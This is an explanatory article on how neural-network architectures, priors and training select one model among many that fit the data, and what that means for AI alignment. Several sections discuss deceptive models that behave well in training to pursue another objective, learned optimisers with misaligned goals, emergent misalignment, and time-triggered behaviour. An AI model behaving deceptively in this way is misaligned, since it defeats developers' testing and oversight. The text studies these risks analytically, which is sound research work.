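# Architecture-restricted priors and minimum-loss model selection in neural networks

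## How training picks one model out of many

An architecture-restricted prior is a probability distribution over the functions a neural network might compute, with zero weight on every function its architecture cannot express. Minimum-loss model selection means choosing the remaining function with the smallest error on the training data, using the prior or a penalty term to break ties. Together they give an idealised account of how training turns an architecture and a data set into one model. They also underlie several proposals in AI alignment, the field that aims to make AI systems try to do what people want. If the architecture and the prior largely determine which model training produces, developers might choose them to produce an aligned model.

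A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the signals passing between units. The architecture, which stays fixed, is the number of units, how they connect and what operation each performs. With its parameters set, the network computes one function from inputs to outputs. The model class, or hypothesis space, is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute with some setting of its parameters.

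Engineers set the parameters at random and then run an algorithm, usually a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), that adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that they routinely reach zero training error. An enormous number of different functions would have the same training error, and training returns one of them.

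### A unit with two weights

A threshold unit with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show the whole process. It takes binary inputs x₁ and x₂ and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0 and 0 otherwise. It has no bias term (a constant added to the sum). The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 Boolean functions, or ways of assigning 0 or 1 to each combination.

The unit can compute six of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. On the input (0,0) the sum is zero whatever the weights are, so the unit cannot compute the eight functions that output 1 there. It also cannot compute AND or XOR. To output 0 on (1,0) and (0,1), AND would need weights that are each zero or negative, but their sum would have to be positive to output 1 on (1,1). XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, would need two positive weights whose sum is not positive. The remaining six functions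 are the model class, and more training data cannot enlarge it.

In the prior over parameters, w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with equal variance, centred on zero. This induces a prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. Each pair of weights is a point in a plane, and the lines w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 and w₁ + w₂ = 0 cut that plane into six wedges, one for each function. The equal-variance Gaussian is the same in every direction, so P(f) is the angle of f's wedge divided by 360 degrees.

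| Function | Weights that compute it | Output on (1,0) | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | both negative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| OR | both positive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| x₁ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| x₁ and not x₂ | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| x₂ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
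| x₂ and not x₁ | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/8 |

These values agree with a general theorem proved by Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. For a random unit of this kind with n inputs, the number of input patterns that produce an output of 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, provided that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged. For n = 2, each count from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4. "Always 0" is the only function with a count of 0 and OR is the only one with a count of 3, so each has probability 1/4. Two functions have a count of 1 and two have a count of 2, so each pair has a combined probability of 1/4. The prior is therefore uneven, although nobody designed it to be. Researchers have measured much stronger unevenness in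 larger networks.

Suppose the training set S holds a single example: on input (1,0) the correct output is 1. Three functions fit it, namely OR, "x₁" and "x₁ and not x₂", and all three have a loss of zero. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the prior reweighted by how well each function fits:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

Mingard and colleagues use a likelihood P(S | f) that is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. The posterior is then the prior restricted to the functions that fit the training set and rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of OR rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the probabilities of the other two functions that fit, "x₁" and "x₁ and not x₂", each rise from 1/8 to 1/4. OR is therefore the MAP estimate, the function with the highest posterior probability. On the input (1,1), which is not in the training set, OR and "x₁" output 1 and "x₁ and not x₂"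 outputs 0, so a unit drawn from the posterior outputs 1 with probability 3/4.

Changing the prior can change the prediction even when the class, the data and the zero loss stay the same. If the two weights have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the probability of output 1 on (1,1) after the same single example is 1/2 + arctan(σ₁/σ₂)/π. With equal variances this is 3/4, as before. If σ₁ is ten times σ₂, it is about 0.97, and it approaches 1 as σ₁/σ₂ grows, because "x₁ and not x₂" requires w₂ to outweigh w₁, which becomes rare. If σ₂ is ten times σ₁, the probability is about 0.53.

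Multiplying both weights by the same positive factor, however, has no effect, because it never changes the sign of the sum. So a developer can change the prior over parameters without changing the prior over functions, which is the one that matters for (1,1).

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure prefer one model to another that fits the data equally well. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes it, in Bayesian terms, as the assumptions about the desired function that precede any observation, and adds that learning algorithms can have biases of their own. Without inductive bias, a learner can't generalize to new inputs. Of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, eight agree with the example (1,0)→1, and four of those eight output 1 on (1,1). A learner that chooses uniformly among the eight has therefore learned nothing from the example about the output on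 (1,1).

Mingard and colleagues ran a larger version of the same comparison, with seven binary inputs and 128 possible input patterns, 64 of them in the training set. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner choosing uniformly among them does no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. A ten-layer network did far better when the target function was simple. The researchers weakened its preference for simple functions by widening the distribution of its initial weights, which has no such effect in the threshold unit. With the wider distribution, the network still reached zero training error but made markedly more mistakes on new inputs when the target was simple. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

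### Fitting the training data and behaving well on new inputs

In statistical learning theory, the empirical error of a classification hypothesis is the fraction of the training sample that it gets wrong, and its true risk is its expected error over the distribution that generated the sample (Sterkenburg, 2024, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*). Empirical risk minimisation picks a hypothesis with the lowest empirical error in a given class. For suitable classes, the theory guarantees that, with enough data, this method probably finds a hypothesis whose true risk is close to the lowest in the class.

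The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training sample. Engineers rely on the same assumption when they test a model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. In the threshold unit example, if the source only produces the input (1,0), then the held-out test set also contains only (1,0). All three surviving functions get a perfect score on that test set, however large it is, but they still disagree about (1,1).

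The usual name for this situation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The paper illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts can be used to estimate that difference but little else. Many pairs of β and D fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting value of D.

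They then looked for the same effect in working systems by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier that was a common baseline at the time, and changing only the random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On a stress test using heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. Choosing the copy with the best standard test score would not have reliably solved the problem, because the correlation between standard and stress-test scores was weak and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate on average, but its stress-test scores still varied between copies.

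The spread matters more here than the fall in accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the wrong function fits the training data best. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model with the lowest possible loss would have used it. Choosing more carefully among models tied for the lowest loss would not fix this problem, which requires different data or a different objective.

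Tests on pixelated photographs show that tied models differ, but not what each model learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied a case where the competing rules are known. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of architecture behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same labels on all the training data. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to nest properly. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same sort. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting fails.

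On these strings, 66 of the models always followed the counting rule, and 28 agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged a string by its first symbol alone. These 18 must have done something else on ordinary strings, because the first-symbol rule would have failed the ordinary test. Many of the remaining models followed no clear rule.

Design choices affected which rule a model learned. Of the 66 strict counters, 61 had one layer, five had three and none had two. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, moved one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. LSTMs, an older architecture that reads its input one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% by the nesting standard, so none of them had learned to count. Chance also mattered. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the training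 data moved a model's score on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. These are tiny networks on an artificial task, and the proportions are not evidence about large systems. The results do show that models with near-perfect held-out accuracy can follow entirely different rules.

Even a single training run may not settle on one model. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports language-learning experiments in which training loss and in-distribution accuracy were steady and nearly the same for every seed, but accuracy on out-of-distribution sentences swung up and down during training for some seeds. For those seeds, how the model behaves on such sentences also depends on when training stops.

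For alignment, the input (1,1) stands for any situation a deployed system meets that its training did not cover. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and so generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing is not enough to assure safety. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever evaluators approve of may give the same answers throughout training. An extreme and worrying case is a deceptive model, which behaves well in training because doing so serves a different objective. If these models give the same answers in training, they have the same loss, so something other than the loss determines which one the developers deploy.

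Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that Bayesian inference can favor a simpler solution even when its loss is slightly higher. They compare two regions of parameter space, one around a simple but misaligned solution u and one around a complex but aligned solution v that fits the data slightly better. Let ℓ be the average loss per example at each solution, and λ a measure of its complexity. With n examples, the posterior weight of a region scales roughly as exp(−nℓ − λ log n). The region around u therefore has more weight until n / log n exceeds (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v), after which the region around v has more. This result applies to real training only to the extent that SGD behaves like Bayesian inference.

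It is harder to establish how much freedom of this kind exists in large language models. The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task makes it misbehave across many unrelated ones. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to look for other solutions. They found no strong run with better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests that much of the selection depended on the starting model.

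A failed search over schedules for one task does not show that no better-aligned solution exists. The measurements are also sensitive to experimental details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers equalised response lengths.

### When no function in the class fits

With an all-or-nothing likelihood, Bayes' rule works only if at least one function in the class matches the data. Suppose the true function is XOR and the training set contains all three non-zero inputs: (1,0)→1, (0,1)→1 and (1,1)→0. None of the unit's six functions gets all three right, so every function has a likelihood of zero. P(S) is therefore also zero, and the posterior is undefined.

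Minimum-loss selection still returns a model, even though none fits every training example. "Always 0", "x₁" and "x₂" make two mistakes each, while OR, "x₁ and not x₂" and "x₂ and not x₁" make one each. The prior breaks the three-way tie by giving OR 1/4 and each of the other two 1/8 (1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 when rescaled to sum to one), so the procedure selects OR, which is wrong on (1,1). The training set included the correct answer for (1,1), so this time the error is not due to missing data.

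OR remains the favoured function however the variances are adjusted. By the theorem of Mingard and colleagues, any weight distribution with the required symmetry gives OR a prior of 1/4 and its two rivals a combined prior of 1/4. A less symmetric distribution could favour another function over OR, but that function would also be wrong, since every prior on this architecture gives XOR zero probability. Showing (1,1) more often in training would increase the loss from OR's mistake on that input, so training would select one of the rivals instead, but still not XOR. Learning theorists call the assumption that the class contains the right function "realizability", and Sterkenburg describes it as a very strong assumption.

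Adding a sufficiently wide hidden layer between input and output enlarges the class to all 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, including XOR. But eight of these functions fit the single example (1,0)→1, compared with three for the threshold unit, so the choice among them depends more on the prior.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is the right tradeoff. He distinguishes restriction biases, which remove functions from the class, from soft biases, which keep every function but prefer some. For example, a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each term that grows with the term's order will fit a straight line when the data lie on one, and can still fit a curve when they do not. He cites experiments in which a soft preference for a symmetry often worked as well as building the symmetry in, and worked significantly better when the data had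 the symmetry only approximately or not at all.

Wilson's case for soft biases is persuasive when the standard is predictive accuracy. A safety argument may need a different standard, because a soft bias only makes an unwanted function improbable, while a restriction makes it impossible. A developer worried about a deceptive model could reasonably care about that difference. However, as the XOR case shows, the wrong restriction can also exclude a function the model needs.

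### What developers can control

Developers can intervene on the class, the prior, the objective and the search, and each intervention depends on an assumption of its own.

Developers use the architecture to control which functions a network can represent. For this to produce an aligned model, those functions must include an acceptable one, and the developers must be able to tell that the functions they excluded are the dangerous ones. Anyone can list the functions a threshold unit cannot represent, but nobody can make such a list for a network with billions of parameters.

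The prior depends on how developers draw the initial weights, on penalties such as weight decay, and on any earlier training. This assumes that they know how changing the distribution of weights alters the probabilities of functions, and that the aligned function ends up more probable than its rivals. Two examples suggest that developers cannot take this knowledge for granted. Rescaling the weights by a common factor left the threshold unit unchanged, and weight decay pushed Li and colleagues' models in different directions at different depths.

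The training objective consists of a loss function and the data used to compute the loss. It can favor an aligned model over a misaligned one only if the two behave differently somewhere in training and the aligned model has lower loss where they differ.

The search is the algorithm that moves through the parameters, including its step size, stopping point and random seed. Everything above about posteriors depends on the search returning each function about as often as its posterior probability, which can fail even for the threshold unit. For example, we can draw the unit's weights from the equal-variance prior, train it on (1,0)→1, and stop as soon as the output is right. If w₁ starts positive, the weights don't change. If it starts negative, a simple error-correcting rule raises w₁ in small steps until it is barely above zero and leaves w₂ unchanged, because x₂ is 0 in the only example.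 The output on (1,1) then depends almost entirely on the sign of w₂. Averaged over all starting points, the trained unit outputs 1 on (1,1) with probability close to 5/8, while the posterior probability is 3/4. Such effects are called path dependence, which is how far the final model depends on the details and order of training, beyond the class, the prior and the data. A developer who wants to steer training through the prior has to assume that path dependence is small or that its direction is known.

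## What an architecture rules out

Engineers already use architectures to remove unwanted functions from the model class, most often by imposing a symmetry.

### Symmetry built into the network

A network f is equivariant to a group of transformations if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group and every input x (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024, *Does equivariance matter at scale?*). For example, if a network that outlines cats in photographs is equivariant to shifts, moving a photograph ten pixels to the left moves the outlines ten pixels to the left. A convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts, apart from effects at the edges, because it applies the same small set of weights at every position.

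A ring of three cells, each holding 0 or 1, shows how much such a rule removes. The ring has eight possible states, and a function can map each state to any of the eight, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 functions. Only 256 of them are equivariant to rotating the ring, because the output in one cell can be any of the 2⁸ Boolean functions of the three inputs, and the rotation rule then determines the other two cells. A convolution that reads only a cell and its right-hand neighbour can compute at most 2⁴ = 16 functions. If it applies the two-weight threshold unit at each position, it can compute only six.

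The restriction also means that a training example can determine the output on other inputs. Suppose the only example is (1,0,0)→(0,1,0). More than two million of the unrestricted functions fit it, and together they give every possible output on (0,1,0). The 32 equivariant functions that fit it all output (0,0,1) there, because rotating the input must rotate the output in the same way.

Unlike the ring, which can turn only by whole cells, a photograph can shift by half a pixel. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) traces violations of equivariance to individual layers and finds them even in networks designed to be equivariant. It attributes most of these violations to aliasing, in which fine detail appears as a false pattern because the pixel grid is too coarse to record it. An architecture may therefore rule out slightly less than its designers intended.

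### Fixed depth and serial computation

A transformer processes all its input tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A longer input adds parallel work but no consecutive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem about what transformers cannot compute.

The theorem compares transformers with circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate counts how many of its input bits are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. The class TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that a family of threshold circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length n, where size grows no faster than a polynomial in n and depth is the same for every n. Uniform TC⁰ also requires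 that a single procedure, using memory proportional to log n, can write out the circuit for any n, which prevents a separate set of answers from being hidden in each circuit.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume log precision: every number inside the transformer takes up at most a constant times log n bits. That is enough to point to any position in the input but too little to store a long input in one number. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit of polynomial size and depth 3 can list them all and look up the answer. Let d⊕ be the constant depth of a threshold circuit that approximately adds n numbers. One transformer layer then takes five stages:

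1. The circuit scores each position's relevance to each other position (depth 3).
2. It adds the scores to get a total (depth d⊕).
3. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the value at that position (depth 3).
4. It adds up the weighted values (depth d⊕).
5. It combines the results into the layer's output (depth 3).

Each layer needs depth 9 + 2d⊕ and encoding the input needs another 3, so a transformer with d layers fits in a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. For 100 layers the depth is 903 + 200d⊕, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a million. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

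This rules out solving systems of linear equations, planning, and Horn satisfiability (a simple form of logical deduction), among other problems. The exclusions concern exact solutions and depend on widely believed but unproven conjectures, for example that uniform TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. They also apply only once inputs are long enough, so a real transformer may solve every instance anyone gives it. The class still allows considerable computation. For example, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that can evaluate TC⁰ circuits written out in its input.

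Horn satisfiability also shows how generating intermediate steps lifts the limit. The input is a list of facts, rules such as "if A and B, then C", and prohibitions such as "not both C and D". The problem is to decide whether they can all hold together. The standard method applies the rules until nothing new follows, then checks the prohibitions. Finding a rule whose conditions are already met takes only a few parallel steps, but a chain of n rules takes this method n rounds, and for large n a fixed number of layers is too few. If the model writes each derived fact into its context and reads it back, each pass through the network can perform one round. After t generated tokens, the computation can be t times as deep as one pass, and t can grow with the problem.

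Merrill and Sabharwal say their setup does not cover models that condition on their own earlier output, such as language models that reason in text before answering. The bound also does not apply to recurrent networks, for a similar reason. They carry an internal state from one token to the next, so they take more consecutive steps on longer inputs. But Merrill and Sabharwal cite an earlier proof that LSTMs, a common recurrent design, cannot evaluate Boolean formulas, which the transformer in their setup can.

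A developer who relied on fixed depth to exclude an unwanted computation would therefore also have to restrict what the model writes for itself. This may have a benefit, because in a transformer without recurrence, any computation too deep for one pass has to go through the generated text, where people can look for it. The theorem does not guarantee that they will understand what they find. Merrill and Sabharwal also raise the possibility that the limit helps learning by usefully constraining the class, but they say they have no evidence for it.

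### Why ordinary networks exclude little

Symmetry and depth constrain how a function treats related inputs and how its computation grows, but they place very little constraint on its outputs on a fixed set of training examples. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard image classifiers after replacing every correct label with one drawn at random, keeping the images, networks and training settings the same. The table gives the results on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Guessing would score 10%.

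| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers, no convolution | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer, no convolution | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

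The same architecture that correctly classified about six in seven new photographs could also memorise random labels, and training on them took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can give any labels whatever to n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Such a network can compute

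f(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ max(a·x − bₙ, 0)

The vector a projects each input to a single number. We can choose a so that these numbers all differ, sort the inputs by them, and place each threshold bⱼ just below the number for input j and above the numbers for any earlier inputs. Hidden unit j then outputs zero on every earlier input, so we can adjust wⱼ to fit the label of input j without changing the network's output on the earlier ones. Setting the weights in this order fits every label.

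CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each made of 3,072 numbers. The construction needs 123,072 parameters to fit all 60,000 images, less than a tenth of the number in the small Inception network. So this modest class rules out no set of answers on the test images, even among its functions that get every training image right.

A convolutional network can still memorize its training images in a lookup table. Convolution only links the outputs for shifted copies of an image, and ordinary photographs are rarely shifted copies of one another. Limiting the network's depth does not prevent memorization either, because a lookup table can compare an input with all its entries in parallel.

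This experiment counts against what had been a natural explanation for good generalisation, that the network's effective class was small. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, random labels force a high error on new data, and in a simple class this error would also have appeared in training. The standard measures of a class's richness have the same problem. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how closely, on average, the best function in the class can match random assignments of +1 and −1 to the training inputs. A class that can match every assignment has the maximum value of 1, so the resulting bound on test error is trivial. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that bounds based only on the architecture are usually too weak, and that a useful account must draw on something more, such as priors, the size of the weights or the bias of the training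 algorithm.

Explicit regularisation generally did not stop networks from fitting random labels. With its regularisers on, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of them. On CIFAR10, the one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on random labels. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation often improved test accuracy, but that networks could generalise without it.

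### When a learned optimiser can appear

A model that can fit any labels can't necessarily run any procedure. A lookup table, for example, can store an answer for every training input, but it does no search or planning. This matters for alignment because some researchers are particularly worried about one kind of procedure, internal optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms, and its objective can differ from the loss that developers trained it on.

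Whether training produces one depends partly on the task. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model in which an environment contains N different situations, each requiring its own policy. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend. It costs f(x) bits to produce a model that performs x bits of search whenever it runs, and training spreads the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives

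(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = x², the best choice is x = N/2, as long as P is large enough to allow it. With two situations the model should do one bit of its own search, and with twenty it should do ten. Search becomes more useful as the number of situations grows, because training effort is divided among all of them, while the model's own search can be applied entirely to the current one.

The architecture determines which models training can produce. The forum version of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic range" for how extensive a set of algorithms training can find. The paper later replaced the term with "model capacity", but the older term is clearer here because a lookup table has a great deal of capacity but almost no range. A wider range is more likely to include an optimiser. Recurrent networks and networks with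 a readable and writable memory have a wide range, and saving intermediate results gives an algorithm more time to finish.

Training must also be able to reach an algorithm in the class. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path of gradually improving models leading to the algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place, so training might never find an optimiser even if it belongs to the class and has a very low loss. The random-label experiment shows that training can reach memorising solutions in ordinary networks, but it doesn't show whether training can reach search.

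Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for simple models to favour optimisers, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of responses. They describe this theoretical work as speculative, and note that without a precise general definition of "optimizer", it is hard to check whether a given network is one.

### Shrinking the class

If a wide algorithmic range makes an unwanted optimiser more likely, developers might try to reduce the range until the optimiser no longer fits. Suppose they cap one resource, such as layers, parameters or memory. Let u be the smallest amount that lets the architecture express some version of the unwanted model, and w the smallest amount that lets it express an acceptable one. A cap c excludes the unwanted model and allows an acceptable one only if w ≤ c < u. If u ≤ w, any cap that excludes the unwanted model also excludes every acceptable one.

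An architecture can rule out an unwanted behavior while still allowing the wanted one if only the unwanted behavior needs a resource that the architecture lacks. For example, sharing weights across positions prevents a classifier from treating the left and right of an image differently, but still allows one that ignores position. Similarly, a class of networks too limited for search still contains a perfect tic-tac-toe player, because simple rules are enough to play the game perfectly. Memory between episodes could be another such resource, since many useful tasks don't require it. Without that memory, a network cannot follow a rule such as "behave differently after the thousandth episode" unless its input gives some clue to the count. However, a deployed system's inputs may reveal a lot about where and when it is running, so removing memory may not rule out such behavior.

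Excluding search may not work for other tasks. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, given realistic computing limits, playing chess and Go at a high level may require search, in which case a class without search would exclude competent players too. They propose that engineers write the search themselves and train a network to supply only the objective, so the learned part can come from a smaller class. They acknowledge that the training data would still leave the learned objective undetermined in unfamiliar situations.

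The condition is hardest to meet when both models search and differ only in their objectives. An aligned optimiser and a misaligned one can use the same machinery, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that some misaligned objectives will usually be simpler than any aligned one. If so, tightening a limit on model size removes the aligned model first. A small model class may also contain only approximations to the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a large capacity "both a blessing and a curse" because it makes learned optimisers more likely but also allows them to represent the right objective accurately.

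A size limit could even encourage search, because training has to get as much performance as it can from a compact model. For a long and complicated maze, a general maze-solving procedure can be shorter than a list of every turn, so a tight limit may rule out the list but still allow the procedure.

Finally, developers would need to know u, and no existing result provides it for a deceptive model. The TC⁰ theorem implies that a transformer cannot do exact, general planning in a single pass. It does not rule out approximate planning over a few steps, which could be enough to do harm.

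### Hard restriction or soft preference

Wilson, who prefers a broad class with a soft bias towards simple solutions, argues that results like the random-label experiment are not mysterious and that long-standing bounds explain them. One such bound applies to a countable set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability P(h) fixed before seeing the data. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

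test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where "test error" means the expected error on new examples from the same source. The size of the class does not appear in the formula. What matters is the prior probability of the hypothesis that training selects. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and no training errors has a test error of at most about 8%. Random labels are different. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign ten labels to 50,000 images, so the functions that fit one assignment have an average total prior probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, and at that value the bound exceeds 100%. One broad class can therefore come with a strong guarantee when the labels have a simple pattern and none when they are noise.

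The bound does not show, however, that a soft preference learns as efficiently as a restriction. Equivariant networks allow a direct comparison, in a setting that suits restriction unusually well because the symmetry is known and exact. Brehmer and colleagues trained transformers to predict how simulated rigid objects move and collide. One design had rotations, translations and reflections built in, and the other was a standard transformer. Over training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), the equivariant design had about half the loss. The fitted curves for a budget of C FLOPs were

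standard: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

By these central estimates, the ratio of the standard network's loss to the equivariant network's falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 over the tested range. But the 95% intervals for the exponents overlap almost entirely (0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267), so the experiment is not good evidence that the equivariant network's advantage shrinks with scale.

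The researchers also tried data augmentation, which trains the standard network on randomly transformed copies of the examples without changing the class of functions it can represent. When data were scarce and training repeated them thousands of times, augmentation made the standard network as data-efficient as the equivariant one. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still did better. These comparisons count idealised operations, but in practice two models with the same count could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

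Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a stronger effect in networks that predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They trained on 34 million examples and measured both FLOPs and hours of computing. The equivariant designs improved faster with scale, so their lead widened. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry, a soft version of the same bias, did not seem to bring the same benefit.

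But their designs differ in more than symmetry, so it is hard to credit the restriction alone for the improvement. Within one equivariant family, performance scaled better when the network could use more detailed geometric features. Those features let it represent more of the functions that respect the symmetry, so this part of the improvement came from a richer class of functions.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that recent generative models for scientific data have tended to drop built-in equivariance, because augmentation performs similarly at large scale, is simpler and takes less compute. Its main example is AlphaFold3, a system for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, which abandoned the equivariant design of AlphaFold2. The paper adds that these projects use transformers on tasks with only a few relevant symmetries, some of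 which transformers learn efficiently.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that networks are less equivariant on test images and on images from other distributions than on their training images, whatever the model class. It also finds that model size, the amount of data, or the training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does.

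## How an architecture weights the functions it allows

An ordinary architecture leaves an enormous number of functions in the model class, but drawing its weights at random produces some of them often and others almost never.

### From weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) study the parameter-function map M, which sends each parameter setting θ to the function the network computes with it. M goes from Θ, the set of possible parameter settings, to F, the set of functions the model can express. The prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the total prior probability of the parameter settings that M sends to f. For the two-weight threshold unit these settings formed a wedge, but in a large network they form a region in a space with thousands or billions of dimensions.

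An even spread over weights gives an uneven spread over functions because these regions differ in size. Each condition that a function places on the weights makes its region smaller. In the threshold unit, "always 0" needs both weights to be negative. Each is negative half the time, so the function's probability is 1/4. "x₁ and not x₂" needs the first weight to be positive, the second to be negative, and the second to be larger in size. Each of these three conditions halves the probability, giving 1/8. With many parameters, the differences multiply. A function that needs 30 more independent fifty-fifty conditions than another is about a billion times less likely.

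### The simplicity bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the functions with large regions are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's full table of outputs. A short program can print a table of all zeros, while a typical random table needs a program about as long as the table itself.

The link to probability comes from a way of describing functions. Suppose a short program can carry out the parameter-function map. That program can work out how likely every function is and assign short codewords to the likely ones. An efficient code of this kind needs about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to pick out f, so

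K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c

where c covers the cost of describing the map and the code. A function with high probability must therefore have a short description. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f)+c), and the version that researchers use in practice is

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the true complexity of f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. If a = 1 and b = 0, a function with a complexity of 20 bits has a probability of at most one in a million, and one with 40 bits at most one in a trillion.

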